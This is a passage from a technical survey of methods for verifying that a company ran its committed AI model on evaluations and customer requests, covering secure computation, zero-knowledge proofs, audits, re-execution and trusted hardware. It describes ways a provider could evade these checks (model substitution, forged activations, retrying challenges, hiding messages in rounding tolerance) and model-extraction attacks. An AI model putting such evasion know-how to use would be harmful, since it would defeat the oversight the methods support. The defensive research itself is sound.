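| BumbleBee (2025) | Homomorphic encryption and MPC, two parties | CPUs | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB | about 2.3 hours |
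| NEXUS (2025) | Homomorphic encryption, one server | Four A100s, 32 requests at a time | 52 seconds | not listed | about 8 minutes |

SIGMA looks fastest partly because its time leaves out the keys. The keys take up 255 to 419 gigabytes per token, and delivering the larger set at 9.4 gigabits per second takes about six minutes, compared with 38 seconds for the calculation. Batching lowers the time for NEXUS, which would take about 28 minutes for a single request. BumbleBee is a hybrid that uses homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and MPC for the other functions.

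Newer work has mostly made small models faster. *MOAI* (2026) uses homomorphic encryption to run BERT on 128 tokens in 2.36 minutes per input on a GPU, averaged over 256 inputs, which implies about ten hours for the whole batch. *EncFormer* (2026), a hybrid system, runs models about 30,000 times slower than they run without encryption. The smaller version of BERT takes 4.5 milliseconds unencrypted on an A100, so it would take more than two minutes with this overhead.

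The largest ordinary transformer that anyone has run with full cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights, a record that has stood since 2024. Das and colleagues also found a mixture of experts with 16.4 billion weights, about 2.8 billion of them active per token, and a 70-billion-weight model with only partial encryption. A mixture of experts such as Llama 4 Maverick saves less work here than in a zero-knowledge proof, because the router's choice depends on both the question and the weights, so the parties have to hide from each other which expert processes each token.

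Researchers' claims of progress are hard to compare. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs among 62 systems and found only one pair whose results were directly comparable, because one system's researchers had reimplemented the other. In most other pairs, the two systems assumed different adversaries or differed in how closely they followed the original model. The cryptography improved in 49 of the 62 systems, but every reported speedup also involved some other change, such as better hardware, larger batches or a simpler model.

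An evaluation is a more realistic use than a chat service because nobody has to wait for each answer. Suppose the laboratory uses SIGMA to put its 738 questions to a 13-billion-weight model. Each question is about 130 tokens long, and each answer is a single letter. The calculation would take about eight hours, and delivering 309 terabytes of keys would take another three days. If the answers were 300 tokens long, the calculation alone would take more than three months.

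### Checking that the company used the right model

Even if these protocols were practical for the company and the laboratory to run, semi-honest security would not be enough. A company that wanted a good score could supply the weights of a safer model, tamper with its messages or, with homomorphic encryption, run any program it liked on the encrypted questions.

Protocols with malicious security can detect tampering during the calculation. One method adds a tag to every shared number. The parties hold shares of a secret key that neither knows, say 8. Along with shares of x = 6, they hold shares of the tag 8 × 6 = 48. If the company adds 1 to its share of x, x becomes 7 and the tag should become 56. The company doesn't know the key, so it doesn't know that it has to add 8 to its share of the tag. In arithmetic modulo 97, it has about a 1 in 97 chance of guessing correctly. Real systems use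 much larger numbers. Only four of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined have malicious security. SHARK, a 2025 system, adds it to function secret sharing.

Malicious security still lets the company choose its input. If it enters another model's weights and then follows the protocol, every tag is correct. So the laboratory also needs proof that the shared weights match the company's published commitment c.

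The parties could recompute the hash H(θ, r) inside the protocol, but this takes a lot of computation for billions of weights. Polynomial commitments require less. After the company has shared its weights, the parties pick a random point and compute the value of the weights' extension there. This value is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by a public number, so each party can compute its share of the value without communicating. The company then proves from its commitment that the value is correct, adding a committed random mask so that the laboratory does not learn the value. The tags prevent the company from lying about its share. If the shared weights differed from the committed ones, their values at the random point would almost certainly differ.

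With malicious security and this check, the laboratory could test a secret model on secret questions and know that the result belongs to c. None of the systems in the table includes the check, and adding it and the tags would increase their times.

### Verification for public models

Two methods published in 2026 make private inference verifiable with much less overhead, but they assume that the model's weights are public. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) observe that a provider that cannot read a prompt cannot tell which parts of it are tests.

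In their method, the customer inserts three "sentinel" tokens at random positions in the prompt. The sentinels affect only one another, so they don't change the answer. The customer picks them from a list of token sequences for which a trusted party has already computed the model's scores. The customer then compares those scores with the ones the provider returns. In tests, rounding differences on GPUs changed the scores by a total of at most 10.9, while a single step of fine-tuning on one example changed them by at least 471, so the customer can easily spot a different model.

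With MPC, however, a server can see the number of tokens and skip some of them. If it skips one of 103 tokens at random, there is a 97% chance that the skipped token isn't a sentinel. A second version of the method, called logit fingerprinting with noise, therefore mixes one of 100 secret noise patterns into every ordinary token. A small trained program on the customer's side then reads the pattern back from the model's output at each position. A server that skipped a token has at most a 1 in 100 chance of producing the right pattern.

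Pal and colleagues combined this method with SIGMA and ran Llama-2-7B with a 128-token prompt. Generating one token took 22.1 seconds, compared with 369.7 seconds for a proof with zkLLM. Generating 100 tokens took 2,260 seconds, compared with 35,860. Their method was more than 15 times faster in both cases. However, they ran zkLLM again for each token, although a single proof can cover a whole answer. A newer system such as Sable, at least 40 times faster than zkLLM by Solberg's measure, would also cut the proof time for one token to about 9 seconds.

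The times for a slower network also look too short. Pal and colleagues report 22.2 seconds per token at 305 megabits per second, but SIGMA sends about 12 gigabytes for a model of this size, which would take more than five minutes at that speed. Their figure may leave out most of the transfer time.

The guarantee is weaker than that of a zero-knowledge proof, because a 1 in 100 chance of escaping detection is far higher than the negligible probability that soundness requires. Honest servers can also fail, because the program identifies the noise correctly at only about 99% of positions. If its errors were independent, an honest server would fail a strict check of all 128 positions 72% of the time. A more lenient check would let dishonest servers skip some tokens. The guarantee also fails if all the servers collude, because they can then read the prompt and find the sentinels.

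*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, August 2026) presents a protocol in which a customer sends a question to two servers. Either server may deviate from the protocol in any way, but the two must not collude. Neither learns the question, and the customer can check the answer using information that the model's owner publishes along with the weights. The protocol is about 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, and the servers do no more work than they would for ordinary inference. To use Llama 2-70B, the customer stores 179 megabytes instead of the full 140-gigabyte model.

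Both methods suit customers who rent a public model and want to keep their prompts private. Neither suits the company in the running example, because the servers running the model need its weights. A laboratory that wants to test a public model on secret questions can instead download the model and run it on its own machines. For a secret model, the suitable cryptographic option is the slower combination of malicious security and a check against the commitment.

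### Trials with private models and private questions

Secure computation has worked in practice for smaller models. *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021) tested a chest X-ray diagnosis network on 1,149 images from seven sites in the United States and India. The study used CrypTFlow2, which turns a model into a two-party protocol, so that a hospital could keep its images private and a vendor could keep its weights private. The network performed as well as it did without the protocol.

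Trials with language models have relied on a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave. This is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and signs a report, called an attestation, identifying the program. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from using an enclave at less than 5%, whereas cryptographic protocols take thousands of times as long as ordinary inference.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic rehearsed such an evaluation in 2024. The public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The session took 28 minutes. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and writing and approving the evaluation code took the rest.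 According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Anthropic could read that code but not the questions.

The first trial with real secrets on both sides followed in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 27, 2026) reported that outside organisations had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The non-profit AVERI used unreleased questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry group MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers.

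The tests ran in an enclave on an H100 in Google's cloud, and OpenMined's program PySyft managed the procedure. Each side first checks the enclave's attestation, then uploads its secrets over an encrypted connection. The code runs only after both sides have approved it, and they agree in advance who receives the results. In the first test, AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the answers themselves. This avoids having to define "safe" as a formula, but the evaluator learns every answer, not just a score.

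Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators still had to trust Google. PySyft lets a party hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out of the enclave. But Gemini's software contained proprietary operations that would have taken Google too long to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code and had to trust that the rest did not copy the questions. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

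An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In this trial the cloud provider also owned the model, so AVERI relied on the enclave to protect it from the company it was testing. Running the enclave on another company's cloud, with independent verification of the attestation, would reduce this conflict of interest.

Trask and colleagues describe how the test worked but give no scores. The procedure also did not link the tested weights to a public commitment, so customers cannot verify that the same model answers their requests. Google could publish a commitment to the weights and have the enclave check that the uploaded weights match it.

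Legal agreements and code reviews took more effort than the computation, and Trask and colleagues want standard procedures to replace much of this work. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. The largest models would need many connected enclaves instead of a single GPU, a setup the trial did not include.

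## Cheaper checks by sampling, re-running and trusted hardware

With FlashProve, a company would need 72 to 94 times as much GPU time to prove its answers as to read the requests. Several other methods need less computation, but each lacks something that a full zero-knowledge proof provides. Sampling leaves most of the calculation unchecked, so it can't give certainty. Re-running the model requires sharing the weights with the checker, so they don't stay secret. Trusted hardware can cover every answer and keep the weights secret, but the customer has to trust the chip's maker.

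### Proving a random share of the answers

Suppose a proof takes 90 times as much computation as the answer itself. If the company proves one answer in 1,000, its total computation rises by about 9%. The customer can't be sure of any particular answer, but random checks, like those in FlashProve-Next, will almost certainly detect frequent cheating. If 1% of a million answers are false, 1,000 random checks have a 99.996% chance of finding at least one. The same 1,000 checks would work equally well for a billion answers, so the share of computation spent on checking falls as the service grows.

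As with the challenges that South and colleagues propose, the company must not know in advance which answers the laboratory will pick. It also must not be able to edit its records afterwards. To prevent this, the company could publish a single hash of all the day's prompts and answers before the laboratory draws its random numbers. Customers can then check that the records contain the answers they received.

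Sampling offers little protection when one false answer can do serious harm. If an attacker tampers with one answer in a million, 1,000 random audits will miss it 99.9% of the time, and that answer may contain malicious code that a bank is about to install. A customer who relies on a single answer for something this important should ask for a proof of that answer before using it.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses random audits with ordinary floating-point models. The auditor poses as a customer and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer. Its questions must look like other customers' questions.

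The company records the model's scores for each token choice, which takes about a kilobyte per token, and sends the customer a commitment to them. In an audit, a program recalculates the scores with 32-bit numbers, following the same choices of tokens and experts. It then measures the distance between the recorded and recalculated probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens when the company served the usual 16-bit version. The figure rose to 1.7% for an 8-bit version and 11% when the much smaller Llama 3 8B produced the answer.

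The test flagged between 42% and 99% of answers from a substituted model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from an 8-bit version of the original model. Even a low detection rate can catch a company that cheats often. If 10% of the answers are false and the test flags just 1% of those, 3,000 audits have a 95% chance of flagging at least one false answer. The estimated false alarm rate is below one in 100,000, and Guo and colleagues suggest tolerating up to three flags a day. At that setting, a company that cheats on 10% of its answers fails on at least 30% of days, so it would be very unlikely to go a month without failing. One that cheats on only 1% would almost never exceed the daily limit, so the auditor would have to add up the flags over a longer period to detect the cheating.

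The method can also check bills. Companies often charge for reasoning tokens that they hide from customers, who therefore can't count them. The audit can show that the number billed matches the recorded choices.

In tests, the recording slowed the service by 1% or less. Guo and colleagues present the framework as independent of trusted hardware, but their prototype does the recalculation inside a TEE, or enclave, on an ordinary processor. This takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer took on GPUs. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the processor's maker, but floating-point calculations are the kind that take longest to prove.

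### Proving random parts of one answer

The company can also save work by proving only parts of a single answer's calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a model into chunks of about half a layer each. The company runs the model and commits to the activations that pass from each chunk to the next, which fixes the whole calculation. A random challenge then determines which chunks it must prove. It always proves the first and last chunks, because they connect the calculation to the prompt and the answer.

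For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, committing to the activations and proving all 47 chunks took 1,256 seconds. Proving only five random chunks and the two at the ends cut the total time to 277 seconds and the proof size from 26 MiB to 1.8 MiB. The time fell by a smaller factor than the number of chunks because the company still has to commit to all the activations.

The largest test used Llama 2 70B, which has 163 chunks. Running the integer model on ordinary processors took 13.5 hours for a text of at most eight tokens. Committing to the activations and proving five chunks then took another 21 minutes, and checking the 4.34 MiB proof took 46 seconds. The method can therefore handle a model of this size, but it is far from practical.

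Three of the five chunks were random picks from the 161 between the two ends. If the company had calculated half of those 161 chunks incorrectly, the check would have caught it 87.5% of the time. But a company that wants a particular false answer can replace the activations at one point and calculate everything after it correctly. Only one chunk is then false, and three random picks have a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of including it. If the company did this in many answers, an auditor would need 160 separate audits for a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

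A penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. A company that cares only about money will not cheat if the expected fine exceeds the gain. At a 1.9% chance of detection, the fine must be at least 54 times the gain, or at least 537 times if the laboratory audits only one answer in ten. Such fines may deter a company from saving a few cents on a cheaper model, but they are less likely to deter an attacker who expects to gain a great deal from one false answer.

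The challenge must come from outside the company. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the company could retry in private until the hash selected only honest chunks. In a test with GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. With the settings of the 70-billion-weight test, the first attempt would select only honest chunks 98% of the time. The auditor can prevent these retries by sending a random number after the company has committed, as long as the auditor accepts only one set of commitments per request.

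Lim and Yong also combined twelve short requests into one calculation. Proving them together took 182 seconds, versus an estimated 1,188 seconds separately. But all twelve share one random selection of chunks, so the auditor gets one chance to catch the company cheating instead of twelve.

The prototype does not mask its proofs, so they may reveal information about the weights. It also uses the elliptic curve BN254, which the Ethereum Foundation's warning covers, and a trusted setup whose secret the researchers generated themselves. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) hides the weights and activations while still proving each layer separately. A chain of hashes shows that each layer starts from the previous layer's output. For a 12-layer model, the proofs total about 83 kilobytes.

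An auditor with little time could check only some of the layers. Wang ranks them by how strongly small changes to their weights affect the model's predictions. For GPT-2, checking the top half of the ranking covered 64.7% of the total sensitivity, compared with 54.3% for a random half. But a company that knows the ranking can cheat in the less sensitive layers that the auditor skips. Wang therefore offers the ranking only as a way to set priorities, and full soundness still requires checking every layer. The speed is also uncertain at realistic sizes. Wang measured complete layers only up to one-sixth of GPT-2's width, and projects that proving all of GPT-2 on a GPU would take about 14 minutes, compared with about 22 seconds for zkGPT on a CPU.

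### Opening random paths through the calculation

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces the proof with random checks. The company commits to its weights in advance and, for each answer, to the complete list of activations, called the trace. The customer picks a number at random from the model's output, and the company reveals it along with all the activations and weights used directly to compute it. The customer then checks the calculation. For example, if the inputs were 2 and 3 and their weights 0.5 and 1, the weighted sum must be 4 before the layer's activation function is applied. The customer next picks one of those inputs at random and checks it the same way, working back through the layers to the prompt.

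For Llama 2 7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove the same inference on the same machine. Checking took 12 milliseconds instead of 2.36 seconds, though the proof was about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. Newer proof systems are dozens of times faster than zkLLM but still take seconds rather than milliseconds.

This faster method provides less secrecy and less certainty. Each check reveals every weight that feeds into the selected numbers. Customers who pooled their results would need about 36,000 checks, on average, to see all the weights in a layer with 4,096 outputs. The company could instead give a zero-knowledge proof that the calculation along the path is correct. Anchuri and colleagues expect this to take much less time than proving the whole model, but they have not built it.

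The method relies on the observation that models with different outputs also have different activations. In tests, the activations of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B differed measurably in every layer, with the largest differences near the output. A company that swaps one for the other and submits the resulting trace should therefore fail the check. The researchers also tried to forge traces by adjusting the activations step by step until they matched a chosen output. They checked about 3.5 million paths through these forgeries, and none came close to passing.

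These experiments do not rule out better forgeries. If a cheater changes one number in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 4,095/4,096 chance of missing it. The customer would need about 12,000 paths and up to 40 gigabytes of data for a 95% chance of catching the change. For language models, the researchers leave security against arbitrary cheating as an open problem.

### Re-running the calculation

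Someone who has the weights can check an answer by running the prompt and the answer through the model again in a single pass. But it is hard to tell cheating from the small rounding differences between GPUs.

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) found that rounding mostly disturbs small activations, so their system, *TOPLOC*, records only the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens. It treats each activation's position and value as a point and stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. Each coefficient takes two bytes, whereas storing a position and value directly would take six. The record takes up about 8 bytes per token.

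The checker recalculates the activations and counts how many differ in order of magnitude. Across different GPUs and software, honest runs produced at most 28 such mismatches out of 128. Runs in which the researchers secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as to always praise tacos, produced at least 67. With the limit set at 38, TOPLOC made no mistakes in the tests, which also covered substituted models. But the margin was small for 8-bit versions, and Ong and colleagues expect slight changes to the weights to be hard to detect.

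A dishonest company can also get around the check entirely by writing the answer with a cheap model and then running the text through the genuine model once to obtain valid activations. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that matching activations show only that the genuine model processed the text, not that it wrote it.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks how the company chose each token. The company and the checker use the same random seed, which gives every possible token a random bonus. The software adds the bonus, multiplied by the temperature, to the token's score and picks the highest total. Suppose the temperature is 1 and there are three candidates:

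| Token | Score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| seven | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| eight | 4.9 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| nine | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

The checker expects "eight". If the company's answer contains "seven" instead, the gap is 0.1, which could be a rounding error, but the gap for "nine" is 2.8, which is much too large. In tests, the checker picked the same token more than 98% of the time, and 300 tokens were enough to identify a 4-bit version almost perfectly. The company doesn't have to record or send anything extra but, as in Sable, the company must not be free to choose the seed.

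An attacker could abuse even a small tolerance by hiding messages in choices that look like rounding errors. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that the tolerance is often unnecessary. Differences between runs usually have known causes, so a checker can reproduce the results down to the last bit if it knows the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions, how the company divided the model among its GPUs, and how many requests it processed together. The exceptions are a few programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

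Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates several Nvidia GPUs on ordinary processors, and it reproduced the calculations of Qwen3-4B exactly. If a company misreports 0.1% of its records, checking 3,200 random answers would have a 96% chance of revealing it. Cankaya's estimates imply that checking this many answers a day for a model with 100 billion active weights would take at least about 30 server processors. The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models.

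Re-running works well for public models, because anyone with suitable hardware can do it. The company in the running example would have to give its weights to an auditor, and customers would have to trust the auditor's report.

### Two servers and a referee

In refereed re-execution, two servers run the same model, and the customer assumes that at least one is honest. If their answers agree, the customer accepts the answer. If they differ, a referee finds out which server is wrong without repeating the whole calculation.

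Each server commits to its intermediate results, and the referee compares the ones halfway through. If they match, the first disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the part that contains it until it finds a single step where the servers agree on the inputs but not on the result, then calculates that step itself. For a calculation with a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds. Anchuri and colleagues describe a version for neural networks and note that the blockchain services Arbitrum and Optimism already settle disputes in a similar way.

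Honest servers must get identical results, so they have to use integer arithmetic or control the causes of rounding differences that Cankaya identified. Both servers also need the weights. If the model is secret, the company must trust the second server's operator to protect them, and customers must trust that operator not to collude with the company.

### Attestation in a trusted execution environment

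A TEE lets the company run its model on a machine that other people can verify. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to test a secret model on secret questions and then link the result to the answers customers receive. The test works as follows:

1. The processor loads the test program into a protected area, encrypts its memory and calculates a hash of the program.
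2. The program creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt files, but only the program can decrypt them.
3. The processor signs the program's hash and the public key, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. The signed statement is the attestation.
4. The company and the laboratory check the signature with the chip maker's public key. They also compare the hash with that of the program they both approved.
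5. The company encrypts its weights and the laboratory encrypts its questions. Both send their files to the program.
6. The program runs the test, and the processor signs the result together with hashes of the weights, the questions and the marking code. The program publishes this second attestation in a public log.

To serve customers, the company loads its model into another TEE, which starts only if the hash of the weights matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the prompt, the answer, the weights and the test result. In the running example, this setup would replace both the proof of the test score and the proofs of inference. The company could keep its usual floating-point model and choose tokens at random, because a TEE can run any program.

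The signature shows which program ran, but people still have to decide whether that program does what it should. Schnabl and colleagues therefore propose publishing the code and build instructions so that anyone can rebuild the program and compare the hash. They liken this to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices. Such a check was not possible in Google's trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, where AVERI could not inspect all of the code.

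TEEs on recent GPUs slow inference down only slightly. Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% for the H100, while Trask and colleagues cite one of less than 5%. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* cost much more to run because Amazon's enclaves ran the model on CPUs. With a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar CPUs without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave reduced speed by only about 10% but required renting a larger machine. The researchers expect a GPU version to cost as little as five times as much as ordinary inference.

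The guarantee fails if someone obtains the chip's secret key, since they could then sign attestations for programs that never ran. Customers therefore have to trust the chip maker to design the chip well and protect its keys, and they also have to trust whoever has physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that attacks published in 2025 can extract secrets from TEEs, but only with physical access, so guarded data centres resist them better. A company that owns the data centre can still open its own machines, which is another reason to use an independent cloud provider.

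The company and the laboratory could also repeat the test on chips from several makers, so that a forger would have to break all of them to fake matching results. But each chip would also hold the weights and the questions, so breaking any one chip would be enough to steal them.

### Comparing what each method requires

The overheads in the table come from different models and machines, so they give only rough orders of magnitude. Every method except re-running also requires a secure commitment or signature.

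| Method | Guarantee | Who must be trusted | What is revealed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of every answer | The committed model produced the tokens that the proof covers | Nobody, if the cryptography and the checking program are sound | Nothing about the weights beyond the answers | 72–94 times the GPU time for reading the requests, with FlashProve |
| Proof of 1 answer in 1,000 | Catches frequent cheating, but probably misses a single false answer | Whoever selects the audits | Nothing about the weights beyond the answers | About 9% extra at an overhead of 90 |
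| Random chunks of one answer (Lim and Yong) | 1.9% chance of finding one false chunk in the largest test | Whoever supplies the challenge and the trusted setup | Possibly some information about the weights | 21 minutes for eight tokens at 70 billion weights, after a 13.5-hour run |
| Random paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | Caught substituted models in tests, but may miss a skilled forgery | Whoever supplies the challenge | The weights and activations that the check opens | 5.8 milliseconds to commit and 3.4 MB per answer |
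| Re-running | Catches differences larger than rounding errors, or any difference if the checker can match every bit | The checker, if the model is secret | All the weights, to the checker | One extra pass per checked answer |
| Two servers and a referee | The right answer, if at least one server is honest | At least one of the two servers, and both to keep a secret model safe | All the weights, to both servers | About twice ordinary inference, plus any disputes |
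| TEE | The approved program and weights produced the answer | The chip maker and whoever has physical access | Nothing about the weights beyond the answers | Under 5% to about 20% extra on recent GPUs |

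## What the verifier still learns

A zero-knowledge proof hides the witness but not the statement. The customer sees the commitment, the prompt, the answer and everything else the checking program needs, so how much the customer learns depends on what the statement contains.

### What current systems disclose

Most statements include the model's architecture, because the checking program needs the number of layers and the size of each table. *TeleSparse* (2025), a system for proving inference, keeps only the weights private and cites earlier work that did the same. Anchuri and colleagues also treat the number of layers and the connections between neurons as public, and Song notes that FlashProve discloses the main dimensions of its model. For networks that classify images, *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists the details that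 proofs reveal, including the order of the layers, the size of the image patch that each filter covers, and any shortcuts that skip layers.

The number format can reveal a little about the weights. Under the basic rounding rule described earlier, a public scale of 0.01 for 8-bit weights means the largest weight in the matrix is 1.27. Solberg deliberately left the random string out of Sable's commitment, so anyone can check whether the commitment belongs to a published model.

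Some newer systems hide the architecture. Guo, Guo and colleagues' scheme commits to it and proves that it is valid. For VGG16, an image classifier, proving 64 results together took 30% longer than with the fastest comparable scheme that reveals the architecture. In *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025) generate an ordinary layer-by-layer proof, keep it private, and publish only a second proof that the first is valid. *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes their later system, zkSMART, which takes less time for deep networks. They expect it to scale to a billion weights, but Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion. FlashProve-Next hides the exact dimensions, but each proof follows a public profile that reveals the model's rough shape.

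The prompt can also be hidden from the auditor. In Wang's NanoZK, an auditor checking an answer sees only a hash of the prompt, taken after the model has converted the prompt into numbers. The company still sees the prompt. The hash includes no random string, so an auditor who could do the same conversion could guess a short prompt and check each guess against the hash.

### Timing and failed proofs

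The service around the proof discloses more. Song lists what commercial services already return with an answer, including the number of hidden reasoning tokens and whether the company reused a stored calculation. FlashProve-Next treats all of this as public. To avoid disclosing more, it makes every proof the same size and releases each one at a fixed time, even if it is ready early. A proof of inference does not stop the attacks described in *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which infer other customers' prompts from the timing of shared storage or read encrypted replies from packet lengths.

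If a system such as Sable, which cannot prove every honest answer, ran a secret model, each failed proof would also reveal something about the model's hidden values. Even at a failure rate of 2⁻²⁰, someone who sent 2²⁰ requests, about a million, would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Song points out that the company cannot solve this by announcing an outage whenever a proof fails, because the announcement would reveal the same information.

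FlashProve-Next instead makes its rounding margins wide enough for every honest calculation to pass, provided that the GPU software rounds as specified. PyTorch, a popular AI software library, did not round that way under one of its default settings. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, 2,268 of 3,024 checked rows in two kinds of matrix product fell outside the margins. A company would have to change that setting before relying on the guarantee.

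### How answers add up

The laboratory can work out the model's exact score from a series of yes-or-no proofs, even if every proof is perfectly zero-knowledge. Suppose each proof shows only whether the score exceeds a threshold that the laboratory chooses, and the model answered 527 of the 738 test questions correctly, a score of about 0.714. The laboratory tries 0.5 (yes), 0.75 (no) and 0.625 (yes), and keeps halving the remaining range. After ten proofs, it knows that the score lies between 0.7139 and 0.7148, a range of 1/1,024. Only 527 correct answers out of 738 would give a score in that range.

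If the laboratory gets a proven score for all 738 questions and another for the same set without one question, it can subtract one score from the other to learn whether the model answered that question correctly.

MPC has the same limitation, because it cannot hide what a party can infer from the output and its own input. In the earlier multiplication example, the laboratory entered 6. If the parties reveal the result, 42, the laboratory can divide by 6 to get the company's secret weight, 7. Similarly, if two companies use MPC to compute the average of their models' scores, each can work out the other's score from the average and its own.

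Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, far too few to reveal billions of weights. But a single answer is enough to reveal a small secret, such as whether the company trained on a particular novel.

### Recovering or copying a model from its answers

Ordinary answers contain much more information than a yes or a no. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that a moderate number of queries could copy simple models, including small neural networks, with high fidelity. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered part of the weights of commercial language models. Zhou and colleagues report in their survey that recovering one layer of some OpenAI models cost less than $20, and that doing the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost an estimated $2,000 or less. The answers also revealed the width of the models' layers. A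 company that pays extra to hide its architecture in proofs may therefore still reveal part of it through its ordinary service.

A competitor can also copy a model's abilities without recovering its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. They spent less than $500 collecting the examples and less than $100 on training. In their own blind comparison, the two models did about equally well. But later that year, Gudibande and colleagues found that such copies mainly imitated the original's style and improved little on tasks that the collected answers did not cover.

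In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues distinguished a copy that is as accurate as the original model from one that also makes the same mistakes. The second is more useful to an attacker, who can look for weaknesses in the copy and then try them on the original.

Training data and hidden instructions can also leak, and *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) treats them as separate targets. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) found that extracting training text tends to take less effort for larger models. A proof can keep the system prompt in the witness, but it cannot stop the model from repeating it in an answer.

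### What a proof adds to a leak

These leaks exist without proofs too, but a proof lets the observer confirm that the answers are genuine. Someone copying the model through cheap resellers might unknowingly train on another model's answers, but if each answer comes with a proof, they can discard the fakes. The company also cannot secretly send altered answers to a customer it suspects of copying, because those answers would fail the check.

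Anyone can check a single-message proof, so the copier could sell the collection to others with evidence that it is authentic. Or if the model recites a patient's medical record, the company could dismiss a screenshot of the answer as a forgery, but it could not dismiss a valid proof that way. An interactive proof would make the answer easier to deny, because it convinces only the customer who took part.

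### Limits on queries and answers

The company can limit the number of requests. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that each of a copier's questions may look ordinary, so the company has to look for patterns over many requests. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, collecting 52,000 answers would take 52 days, but someone with 52 accounts could finish in one. Zhou and colleagues also found that researchers test defences on commercial services less than half as often as they test attacks, so it is unclear how well such defences work in practice.

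For proofs about scores, the company and the laboratory can limit what is revealed by agreeing on the questions beforehand. If scores range from 0 to 1, ten evenly spaced thresholds fixed in advance narrow the score to an interval of width 1/11, whereas ten thresholds each chosen after the previous answer can narrow it to 1/1,024. Often a single pass mark is enough. The agreement should also say when the company may refuse to answer, because if it refuses only after seeing the result, people will suspect that the result was bad.

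### Adding noise with differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, uses random noise to limit what an answer reveals about any one entry in a dataset. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every set S of possible outputs and all datasets D and D′ that differ in one entry. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so changing one entry makes no outcome more than 10.5% likelier.

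Suppose the dataset records whether the model answered each of the 738 questions correctly. Changing one entry changes the number of correct answers by at most 1. The company can therefore meet the definition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) with scale 1/ε = 10. The published number is off by 10 questions on average, or 1.4 percentage points, and by less than 30 questions, or about 4 points, in 95% of cases. The laboratory can no longer learn the result on a single question by subtracting two scores, because the noise is much larger than the difference. A test with 738 questions already has a margin of error of 5 points from random sampling, so one noisy score is still useful.

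Each further answer weakens the protection. Ten answers with ε = 0.1 each add up to ε = 1, so one entry can make a set of results up to 2.7 times as likely. Keeping the total at 0.1 would require ε = 0.01 per answer, which would raise the average error to 100 questions, or 13.6 points. That is too much for most purposes. As in differentially private training, the company must also prove that it drew the noise fairly.

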